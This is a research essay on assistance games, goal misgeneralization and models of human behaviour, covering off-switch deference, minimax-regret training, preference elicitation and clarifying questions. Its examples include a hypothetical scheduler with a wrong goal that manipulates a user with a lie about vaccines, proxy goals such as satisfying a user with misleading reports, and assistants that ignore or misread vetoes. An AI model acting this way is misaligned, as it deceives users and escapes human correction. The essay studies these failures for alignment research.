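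Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, received ten worked examples of a dialogue about arithmetic. In each, the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When tested with one or three unknowns, it asked the right questions. With no unknowns, it still asked a question, replying "What's 6?" to "6 + 2", although its instructions were to give the answer when it knew every value. Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering. Questions help an assistant give the right answer, just as keys help an agent open chests in the chest maze, but a network can learn to pursue either for its own sake.

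In the other example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. In training, an expert bot often walked the correct route, so the agent learned to follow it. Shah's group then replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the negative rewards it was receiving. Many of the group's other examples were designed to show this kind of failure, but other researchers had built this agent for a different purpose.

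The off-switch game shows what this would mean for deference. In the earlier example, the action was worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and waiting for a rational human was worth 9. If the human at the switch is so confused that she blocks every good action and allows every bad one, waiting is worth −5, acting is worth 4 and switching off is worth 0. An exact solver that had learned this about her would act without waiting, but a network that had learned to wait whenever a person stands at the switch would still wait.

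That network is too deferential, which makes it less useful. Too little deference is more dangerous. If every veto in training was the same typed command, a network could learn to stop for that command and carry on when a user says "hang on, I'm not sure about this".

Longer games can produce a similar shift. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. In training games of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An assistant trained on short conversations might likewise keep asking about a user's wishes after the answers stop being useful.

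### Proxies for the human's reward

An assistance game offers several goals that would earn nearly as much in training as the human's own reward.

| Learned goal | Why it scores well in training | Where it departs from the human's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the simulated human would do next | Most of her moves are good ones | She makes a mistake, or the assistant could do something useful that she can't |
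| Complete the most typical goal | Most training goals are typical | The user wants something unusual |
| Please the model that plays the human | A satisfied simulated user has usually got what she wanted | A real user is satisfied by a misleading report |
| Defer to signals like those in training | Those signals always carried the human's real objection | She objects in another way, or someone else sends the signal |

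The reward need not favour any of these. Approval earns no reward in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, but it can still become the learned goal if it coincides with reward, as the right-hand wall coincided with the coin. Approval may also be easier to learn, because in their proposed version for language models the simulated user reacts to every message, while the reward comes only at the end.

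*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes copying human drivers as a natural-seeming proxy for driving well, and warns that progress on a proxy can come at the expense of the true objective. An assistant that has learned to predict a person's next move has likewise learned a proxy for helping her, and will repeat her mistakes.

### A wrong belief and a wrong objective

Shah's group illustrates wrong goals with a flight-booking assistant that learns from a user's past choices. The user, Alice, dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples, she always picks the only non-stop flight on offer. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 predict the same choices, because the strong dislike of stops decides every case. An assistant that learns those weights instead will pick an expensive night flight over a cheap daytime one.

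In an assistance game, learning the wrong goal means having a wrong belief about θ. The assistant still looks for the preference weights that explain Alice's choices and books accordingly. If Alice rejects the expensive night flight for a cheap daytime one, the wrong weights no longer fit, and the assistant drops them. An assistant that had kept both sets of weights as possibilities would have seen that they led to different flights and could have asked her first.

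Another of the group's hypothetical examples has a wrong objective. An AI scheduler learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life, which then consists of restaurant dinners. It could have learned to book what Alice prefers or simply to book restaurants. Suppose two schedulers, one with each goal, both give a probability of 0.95 to Alice wanting a restaurant. She asks for a video call, which she would do with probability 0.9 if she wanted one and 0.01 if she didn't. Bayes' rule gives both schedulers the same new belief that she wants a call:

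0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.83.

The scheduler with the right objective now books the call. The other values a restaurant booking equally whatever Alice wants, so it uses the 0.83 only to predict how much she will resist. In the imagined dialogue, this scheduler reminds Alice of the curry she has been missing and then falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. More evidence about her wishes would help it persuade her but would not make it more inclined to do as she asks. Changing its goal would take further training on cases where she wants something other than a restaurant booking.

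Behaviour alone may not show which fault an assistant has. A network whose implicit prior gives a goal zero probability ignores evidence for that goal, however strong. A robot with the right objective but a poor human model can do the same, as Lazarski and Fisac found with block-building. Reading the assistant's belief, for example from AssistanceZero's θ head, would help to tell these cases apart. If the user wanted a bridge and the head predicted one, but the assistant kept building a house, the objective would be the likely problem. If the head still predicted a house, the evidence had not corrected the belief.

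### Assistants that fail on natural movements

No published experiment appears to train a network in an assistance game and then test specifically for a misgeneralized goal. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistant on new houses, but these came from the same collection as the training houses. The closest experiment is in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), where a simulated robot arm helps a seated person scratch an itch on her arm. Both get reward for scratching the right spot and lose reward for touching her anywhere else, and only the person knows where the itch is. The robot therefore plays an assistance game in which θ is the location of the itch.

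The researchers first trained the robot with a synthetic human, reaching a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning to produce humans that made the robot fail while still moving naturally. Each of these humans maximizes

−(robot's reward) − λ × (difference from the original human's movements).

With λ at 0, the simulated person does whatever harms the robot's score most. As λ grows, her movements come closer to those of the original human. A separate network estimates how much her movements differ from the original human's by learning to tell the two apart. The researchers trained a simulated person for each of many values of λ and traced a frontier showing how far they could lower the robot's score at each level of naturalness. The robot failed many times at intermediate levels, where the person's movements still looked ordinary.

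Two robots whose training differed only in the random seed had different frontiers. One of the researchers deliberately tried to break both and found that simply extending an arm sent the less robust one into an unstable rotation. The frontier also included failures worse than any that eight novice users or this expert produced in virtual reality at the same level of naturalness.

The area under the frontier summarizes how vulnerable a robot is, and lower is better. The ordinary robot scored 0.630. One existing method for making training more robust lowered this to 0.584, but success with the original human fell to 83 per cent. A second method scored 0.668, worse than the ordinary robot, with 95 per cent success. Continuing the ordinary robot's training on the failures the search had found lowered the area to 0.473 and kept success at 100 per cent.

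These results show that an assistant can score almost perfectly with its training partner and fail with someone who moves a little differently. They don't show that the robots learned a wrong goal, because spinning out of control is a loss of competence, and the robots might also have inferred the wrong itch location. The method could be adapted to look for wrong goals by searching for natural human behaviour under which the assistant stays skilful and has the right belief about θ but still earns little reward. The definition of natural behaviour comes from a synthetic human, although the judgements of 15 novice users broadly agreed with it.

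### Training against the worst case

Training that maximizes average reward puts little pressure on a network to abandon a proxy that rarely fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this into a theorem and proposed another objective. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return:

regret of a policy in a level = best possible return in that level − the policy's return.

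Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a proxy gives the right behaviour in 99 per cent of training levels. In the other 1 per cent, pursuing it earns 0 where the best policy earns 1. The proxy-seeker's average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may return this policy. If the proxy fails in nearly all the levels the agent meets in use, its average return there will be close to 0. By the theorem, this outcome is possible whenever the share of training levels where the proxy fails is no larger than the margin of error in training. The theorem does not establish how likely the outcome is.

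Minimax-regret training instead has an adversary choose the levels where the policy's regret is highest. The adversary would give the proxy-seeker only levels from the 1 per cent, where its regret is 1. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level and so has a worst-case regret of 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, so its average regret is at most ε for any mix of those levels, including the mix it meets in use.

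Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds modelled on Langosco's experiments. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the proxy failed, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. Networks trained in the ordinary way on a fixed mix of levels misgeneralized until that share reached about 10 per cent in the corner and chest worlds, and about 1 per cent in the dish world. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, so the variety needed depends on the task.

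In the corner world, every regret-based method generalized correctly at a share of 1 per cent, and some did so at lower shares. The most flexible adversary, which could also edit levels, succeeded in all three worlds at every share above zero when it was given the true best return for each level. In practice, an adversary has to estimate that return. When its estimate was the best return the agent had achieved in the level, it did worse than ordinary training in the chest world, because the agent rarely opened enough chests by chance for that estimate to be accurate.

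The proof does not transfer directly to an assistance game because the assistant cannot see θ. Without any evidence from the user, no policy can be perfect for every possible user, so some regret is unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a modified guarantee for hidden information that allows for this unavoidable regret. The objective can still improve behaviour. Suppose that 95 per cent of users want task A and 5 per cent want task B, that the right task earns a reward of 10 and the wrong one 0, and that asking first reduces the reward by 1.

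| Policy | Average reward | Regret with an A user | Regret with a B user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A at once | 9.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask, then do the right task | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Training for average reward favours doing A at once, while minimax-regret training favours asking, which earns 0.5 points less per user on average. Minimax-regret training also lets an adversary choose the mix of users, so B users may appear far more often in training than in reality, and a network that learns this mix as its prior will overestimate how common they are.

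The guarantee also covers only the levels the adversary can reach, and it assumes the reward is reliable there. The problem of a user who wants C remains if nobody can generate C. For cases where no available training level exposes the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to earlier work in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation can ask an expert for help at a penalty.

An adversary that controls the simulated human can make any assistant perform badly by refusing to cooperate. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, addressed this by first training a generative model of cooperative partners. The adversary could choose only among partners this model produced, and it searched for those with whom the learning agent fell furthest short. The resulting agent achieved the best results to date with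 real people in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Both players in Overcooked know the goal, so the result is evidence that the agent can adapt to different partners, but gives little evidence that it can infer what they want.

### Goals left over from earlier training

A language model trained on an assistance game would already have been through several other kinds of training, and might keep goals from those stages. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used 8 × 8 mazes to study whether earlier goals survive later training. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. The 276 test environments each contained a different pair of objects from a set of 24 colour and shape combinations, and some included a colour and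 shapes that no agent had seen in training.

The agents' choices in these mazes were fairly coherent, although training had not directly pushed them towards coherence. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two objects' scores set the probability of choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward, and established preferences made new ones harder to form.

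To explain this, they simulated training with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and training on an object raises those numbers equally until its value reaches a fixed target. If the target is 4 and all numbers start at 0, training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2, so a second stage of training on red rings adds only 1 each to red and ring. Ring ends at 1, but would have reached 2 if the agent had trained only on red rings. The red cross is now worth 5 and the red ring 4, so the agent would choose the cross about 73 per cent of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

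In the full model, some features can also matter more than others, and training on one feature can affect another. Brown and Young fitted 57 shared settings to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

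If language models behave similarly, a network that had already learned to seek raters' approval might learn little else from an assistance game, because seeking approval would already earn most of the reward. This is a long extrapolation from small mazes. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training sequence.

In large language models, it is harder to tell whether a bad goal came from misgeneralization, because it is often unclear whether the reward was correct. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, as a possible case of misgeneralization. OpenAI trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and carried this over to harmful ones. However, OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness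 first, so they may have rewarded such answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise distinguishes imperfect goals from wrong lessons drawn from training data. As an example of an imperfect goal, it cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

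## Learned models of human behaviour and their errors

An assistant with the right objective can still serve the wrong wishes, because it learns about θ only through a model of how people act. That model supplies the likelihoods in the Bayesian update, and if they are wrong, the assistant's belief about θ will be wrong too, even if the rest of the calculation is exact.

Under the usual model, noisy rationality, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the person, so a higher β means more reliable choices. Suppose a user wants a folder either deleted or archived, each with probability ½, and clicking the right button is worth 1 more to her than clicking the wrong one. She clicks the right button 73 per cent of the time if β = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time if β = 5. If her true β is 1 and the machine assumes 5, it assigns 99.3 per cent probability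 to her wanting the folder deleted after a single click on "delete", though it will be wrong in 27 per cent of such cases. If deleting is worth +10 when she wants it and −50 when she doesn't, the expected harm from deleting, N, is 13.4 on the correct belief and only 0.3 on the machine's. The gain from waiting can't exceed N, so the machine's overconfidence removes nearly all its incentive to check with her.

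### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour for training their Minecraft assistant. Two were networks that learned to build houses for reward. One used AlphaZero, and the other used PPO with an extra term that favours varied actions, which approximates noisy rationality. Three more learned to imitate recordings of five people playing 18 games, half of the games alone and half with an experienced player assisting. One learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from both. The last three combined each imitator with a tree search like AssistanceZero's. The imitator's probabilities guided which moves the search tried, so these models favoured moves that were both rewarding and typical of people.

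The table gives each model's cross-entropy and how much of a house it built on its own. Cross-entropy is the average of −log of the probability the model gave to what a person actually did, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | Built after 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
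| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation and search, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| Imitation and search, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 42% | 74% | 92% |
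| Imitation and search, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15 per cent for the person's actual move, and 12.23 to about five in a million. The reward-only models are bad likelihoods because they build far faster than people do and give most human behaviour a very low probability. The imitators predict single moves well but build too slowly, which Laidlaw's group attributes to small errors that accumulate over a game. Adding search restores the pace but makes predictions slightly worse. The balance depends on the constant c in the search formula. At c = 10, the model trained on all the games outpaced people for most of the game and predicted them less well. At c = 50, it predicted better but had built only 65 per cent after ten minutes.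 The researchers chose c = 30.

Memory also helped the imitator trained on all the games, whose cross-entropy for people playing alone rose from 1.89 to 2.13 without it. In theory, the human in an assistance game needs to look only at the current state and θ, but real players differ in skill, and a network with memory can adjust to the player it is predicting.

Laidlaw's group then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it for 100 games with each of the others. In most pairings, the share of the house completed stayed the same or rose while the simulated human did less work. Assistants trained with the models that combined imitation and search did best overall, and those trained with the reward-only models did worst. This is a limited test of how an assistant would work with strangers, since six of the eight models learned from the same five people. The later study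 with 16 participants is better evidence.

### When a better predictor is a worse guide

The best predictor in the table did not produce the best assistants. This may only be because it built too slowly, but Milli and Dragan (2019) proved more generally, in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals.

Their proof is a small example that can be described using walkers, who each have goal A or goal B and can turn left, go straight or turn right. In nine observations, walkers with goal A turned left twice and went straight once, while walkers with goal B went straight twice and turned right four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A rival model is identical for goal A but reverses the frequencies for goal B, so that walkers go straight two thirds of the time and turn right one third. The accurate model gives the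 nine observations four times the probability that the rival does.

A machine that considers the two goals equally likely can use either model to infer a walker's goal. Going straight is the only ambiguous action. When a walker goes straight, the accurate model leaves the machine at 50:50, while the rival gives goal B a probability of ⅔, and B was the goal in two of the three cases. Over all nine observations, the product of the probabilities assigned to the true goals is 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with its rival. (The paper includes an extra factor of ⅔ in the second figure, but its own data give 0.148.) The rival does better because people with goal B make up two thirds of the data but only half of the machine's prior, and the error in the rival's likelihood happens to offset the error in the prior. Correcting the human model without correcting the prior would therefore make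 this machine's beliefs worse.

### The belief ceiling

Noisy rationality can mislead a robot even about a person who never errs, because it treats her as acting for the task alone, as if nobody were watching. The block-building example of Lazarski and Fisac shows how. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the robot will each add one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A perfect builder working alone therefore places her block at the side with probability 1 for the wide shape and ½ for the tall one. A robot that starts with a belief b in the wide shape and sees her place a block at the side arrives at

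b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the most the robot can learn from her move, because the calculation already treats her as perfectly reliable. The robot will build the wide shape only if its belief that she wants it exceeds ½, which requires b to be above ⅓. If b is below ⅓, she gets the tall shape whichever block she places. If she places the side block, the robot adds the block on top. If she places the block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the side block.

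A ceiling like this exists whenever every best move for one goal is also a best move for another. If the true goal has k best moves and its rival has m, including all of those k, then one of the shared moves can raise the robot's belief in the true goal from b to at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When k equals m, the robot learns nothing from the move.

The robot can escape the ceiling by taking into account that she knows it is watching. Lazarski and Fisac have it imagine a person who expects a literal robot, one that updates its belief as above and then chooses its reply by noisy rationality. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. If b is 0.2 and the literal robot's β is 1, it answers a side block with another side block 34 per cent of the time, and a top block with another top block 12 per cent of the time. The imagined person's expected rewards are then:

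| Her goal | She places at the side | She places on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to prefer the top, so a block at the side is evidence for the wide shape. If the robot uses these preferences as its likelihood and assumes a perfectly rational person, its belief in the wide shape rises to 1 after a side block, whatever its prior. If it instead models the person with a β of 5, its belief rises from 0.2 to 0.71, which is enough for it to build the wide shape. With a β of 1, its belief reaches only 0.31, and it still builds the wrong shape.

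The two moves differ for her only because the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best reply, both moves would lead to the tall shape, and she would have no reason to prefer either. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the differences in the table shrink exponentially, and a person would have to be ever more exact to act on them. Lazarski and Fisac also describe the resulting convention as a focal point, like noon as a default time to meet, which may be a more plausible account of how real people would arrive at it. Their guarantee covers games in which the human loses nothing by signalling, so it does not cover the paperclip game, where the human sometimes gave up value on her own items to teach.

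### Whether people signal on purpose

The robot that expects signals makes a new mistake with people who don't signal. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, matching the robot's prior of 0.2. A person who wants the tall shape and acts as if alone places her block at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wide shape. The table shows how often each robot builds the wrong shape, assuming that people who signal do so perfectly.

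| | She acts as if alone | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Robot that expects signals | 40% | 0% |

Milli and Dragan proved that this pattern holds in any game where human and robot share a payoff. A literal robot with a signalling human does at least as well as a signal-reading robot with a literal human. By definition, the signalling human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would. The literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal human, so a signal-reading robot can't do better with her. If a designer doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet, it is therefore safer to assume that she is literal.

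They also tested the assumption on recorded behaviour from 60 online participants. Each moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour could be harmless or cost points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants played for points, while others knew that another person would learn from their moves. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately than the signal-reading robot even from the people who were trying to teach, though in that group the difference was not significant. Only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers fitted the signalling model better than the literal one. When the researchers simulated people who signalled only 70 per cent of the time, the signal-reading robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, still better than the literal robot's. The mixture of literal and signalling behaviour therefore explains only part of the result, and people must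 also depart from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block example supports this, since the people whom the literal robot fails can do nothing about it, while everyone whom the signal-reading robot fails could have had the right shape by placing the block on top. But in this example the signal-reading robot performs better on average only if more than half of people signal. The grid experiment doesn't settle how many would, because its participants gave demonstrations for another person to study. People might soon learn the convention after a robot misreads them a few times.

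### People who are still finding out what they want

An assistance game assumes that the human knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In its game, a person repeatedly asks for one of several options with unknown payoffs. The robot decides which option she gets, and only she sees the payoff. If she already knew the best option and asked for it most often, the robot could give her whatever she had requested most.

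A robot that books whatever a person requests most often can settle permanently on the wrong option if that person is still learning what they like. Suppose a new café would suit a woman better than her usual one, but her first visit falls on a bad day. She goes back to requesting the usual café, the robot keeps booking it, and neither learns that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot and a learner of this kind can get stuck with the worse option.

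They then trained recurrent networks with PPO to assist five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four options, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person learns | Network trained with this learner | Network trained with someone who already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
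| Stays after a payoff, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are promising or uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal learning rule | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A network trained with the wrong kind of person did more harm than good for all but one of the learners. For three of the five learners, a Bayesian observer that assumed the person knew her preferences also gave the true payoffs less probability after five choices than before the first. The person who stays with an option that pays off and switches otherwise learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because the robot can tell exactly from her next request whether the last option paid off.

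In a variant where the robot could either choose for the person or let her choose, the network trained with a learner first tried out options on her behalf, then watched what she picked, and then settled on one. The network trained with someone who already knew her preferences did not explore. The people in these experiments were all simple programs, so the size of the effect in real life is unknown. But the trained networks did learn the mistake about the person from their training partner, without anyone programming it in.

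### Obedience under a wrong model

These errors matter more when the machine may overrule the person. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. If the human sometimes errs and the robot's model is correct, a robot that infers θ from her orders and acts on it gets more reward than one that always obeys. Any such gain requires the robot to disobey sometimes.

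The researchers then gave the robot wrong models of the human. A wrong β can change what a Bayesian robot does, because β determines how much her orders count against the prior. A wrong β makes no difference to a robot that ignores the prior and acts on the θ that makes her orders most probable. In their game, the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features and θ is the list of weights, so the probability of an order depends only on β times θ. Doubling β therefore halves the estimated weights, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

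In simulations with ten relevant features, leaving out features the human cares about was more harmful than including irrelevant ones. A robot missing some relevant features disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still ended up with the full benefit of using its own judgement.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to detect missing features. After a single order, the robot that ignores the prior should nearly always agree with it, because some θ makes almost any order the best one. Frequent disagreement is therefore a sign that the robot's list of features is incomplete. The researchers had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking how often its estimate from each order alone would have led it to choose the ordered action. If agreement was too low, it stayed obedient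 for good. This robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The check depends on knowing the expected rate of agreement, which in this case can be derived from theory. For a trained network, engineers would have to estimate that rate by testing the network with simulated people, which again requires modelling people correctly.

### How much error the design can bear

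Researchers disagree about whether a small error in the human model could be catastrophic. Pessimists argue that it would lead to a slightly wrong θ, and that a powerful machine pursuing that θ could destroy most of what people value. Shah counts this possibility against assistance games but isn't sure that the argument is right. He questions whether the model could so easily be wrong enough that the machine fails to learn that killing people is bad, when there is so much evidence that they don't want to be killed. If narrow safety margins were the only objection, he would still want a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for designs with wider margins.

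A crude model of human behaviour can still learn what people want from enough data if its errors only weaken the evidence. Suppose that each of 1,000 independent observations should double the odds that people want to live, but the model multiplies them by only 1.1. The odds still grow by a factor of about 10⁴¹. If the model instead gets the direction slightly wrong and multiplies the odds by 0.99 each time, the same observations cut them by a factor of about 23,000, and more data makes the belief less accurate. A wrong value for the rationality parameter β usually only weakens the evidence, but mistaking a habit for a wish, or a first bad experience for a settled taste, can reverse it.

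Another participant in the same discussion raised a harder case, in which a machine learns only from people's actions and must rank distant futures that nobody has ever chosen between. Ordinary actions hardly affect which of those futures comes about, and noisy rationality is a poor model of how people act on preferences about them. Taken literally, it predicts that someone who wants a wonderful future will spend today writing whatever short program would bring it about. The machine's conclusions would then depend heavily on details of the model that no one has reason to trust.

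Shah agreed that noisy rationality would work badly if the machine applied it to something like muscle movements. But he expected any realistic system to learn from speech as well, and people can say that a future of slavery would be terrible. The machine couldn't take every statement at face value, but he thought that enough work on the human model might produce acceptable results. The other participant had already doubted that evidence other than behaviour would be easy to use, since words are vague and people can compare whole futures only if they have the right information about them.

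What people say is probably most useful for identifying the worst outcomes, which nearly everyone plainly rejects, and least useful for choosing between futures that sound equally good. Interpreting it also requires a model of human behaviour, since people exaggerate, joke and say what is polite. Shah would ideally use an AI system's own abilities to improve the human model while people can still switch the system off. The off switch would then matter most while the human model was still poor, but that is also when the machine is most likely to be confident about the wrong thing and act without waiting.

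## Language models as the source of hypotheses about what a user wants

Speech is the easiest way for people to reveal what they want, but it is also the hardest evidence to put into a formula. An engineer can list the goals and write a model of human behavior by hand for a block-building game, but not for most of what people ask a chat assistant to do. Several research groups have therefore kept the belief over θ in ordinary code and used a language model to supply the hypotheses. These hypotheses reflect whatever assumptions about people the model learned from its training text.

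### Borrowing a prior or a likelihood

In the simplest design, used in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a prompted language model asks a person questions, and a language model then predicts her preferences from the transcript. The system keeps no explicit probabilities for what she might want, so any uncertainty about her preferences is represented only inside the model.

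*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a narrower role. The paper's system, OPEN, predicts which news articles a person would rather read. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. θ is a list of ten weights, one for each feature. The prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero, with a wider curve for features that GPT-4 ranked higher. The language model therefore determines which tastes the system can represent and which are likely to be strong, but not whether the person likes or dislikes a topic.

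The likelihood in OPEN is noisy rationality with β = 1, so a person whose θ scores one article 2 points above another picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.88. The program keeps a large sample of possible θs, reweights them after each answer, and selects the comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns that comparison into a readable question with two example articles.

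Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each version of the system, who answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of real New York Times articles. OPEN predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers, so some of the benefit came from tracking feature weights outside the language model. The language model's written questions also helped, since people who saw bare lists of features instead were significantly worse at conveying their tastes. One participant who had talked to GPT-4 without the Bayesian part complained that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", which the researchers attribute to GPT-4 relying too much on its prior. However, OPEN never adds to its ten features. If a reader cares mainly about length and GPT-4 left length off the list, none of OPEN's questions will reveal it.

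*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply part of the likelihood instead of the hypotheses. The assistant, CLIPS, helps a person reach one of four gems in a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. The program lists the gems itself and treats each as equally likely to be the person's goal. For each gem, it plans how the two players would fetch it together and assumes that the person says part of that plan aloud. The language model gives the probability of her exact words for each command she might have meant, and the program multiplies the total by the probability of her movements. If she asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, her path helps to show which one she needs.

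An assistant that learns while it acts must not count its own behaviour as evidence about the person. If CLIPS did, then after standing still for a while it could infer that the person wanted a gem she could reach without help. CLIPS therefore updates only on what she does and says.

Over 30 problems, CLIPS gave the user's true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 when it had only her words and 0.31 when it had only her movements. GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can read images, averaged 0.29 when given a picture and the instruction, though a current model might do much better. A hundred people who judged the same problems averaged 0.67.

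CLIPS never asks questions. It evaluates each action by the expected cost of the rest of the task, assuming the goal becomes known immediately afterwards, so it assigns no value to learning the goal. Tan and colleagues left asking questions for future work, and Tan also belongs to the group that built the next system.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues use a language model for nearly every part of the calculation in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. In their version of the assistance game, θ is an intent written in plain language, and the user's reward is the quality of the final result minus a penalty for reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions. Their system, REVOIR, takes the following steps at each turn of a conversation.

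1. The language model proposes up to five intents that the user might have. It sees the conversation and the weighted list from the previous turn, so it can keep, drop or replace intents.
2. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits what the user has said. Code divides each rating by the total, and the resulting weights stand in for the posterior.
3. It drafts a reply and rates how well that reply would serve a user with each intent. The weighted average, minus the cost of the reply, is the value of acting.
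4. It proposes five questions. For each question, it plays a user with each intent in turn and writes that user's answer. The system then repeats steps 2 and 3 as if it had received the answer. The weighted average of the results, minus the cost of the question and the answer, is the value of asking.
5. Code compares the two values. The system asks its best question only if asking is worth more than acting.

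With five questions and five intents, the model writes 25 imaginary answers before each decision. (These are the settings for question answering. For household planning, the researchers changed the numbers and the way of turning ratings into weights.)

One test question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the system lists only these two films and rates their fit at 8 and 2, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

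| Intent | Weight | Answer "Gwenn" | Answer "Attenborough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1947 film | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| The 1994 remake | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The better immediate answer is "Gwenn", worth 0.8. If the system first asks which film she means, it can then give the right answer, worth 1. Asking is therefore better as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.2. With a penalty of 0.1, asking is worth 0.9.

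A question has value only if the answer could change what the system does. Suppose the system also can't tell whether she is asking for a quiz or for an essay. If the two were equally likely, asking which would gain one bit of information, but the best reply would still be "Gwenn", so the question has no value. An assistant that picks questions by information gain might ask it anyway.

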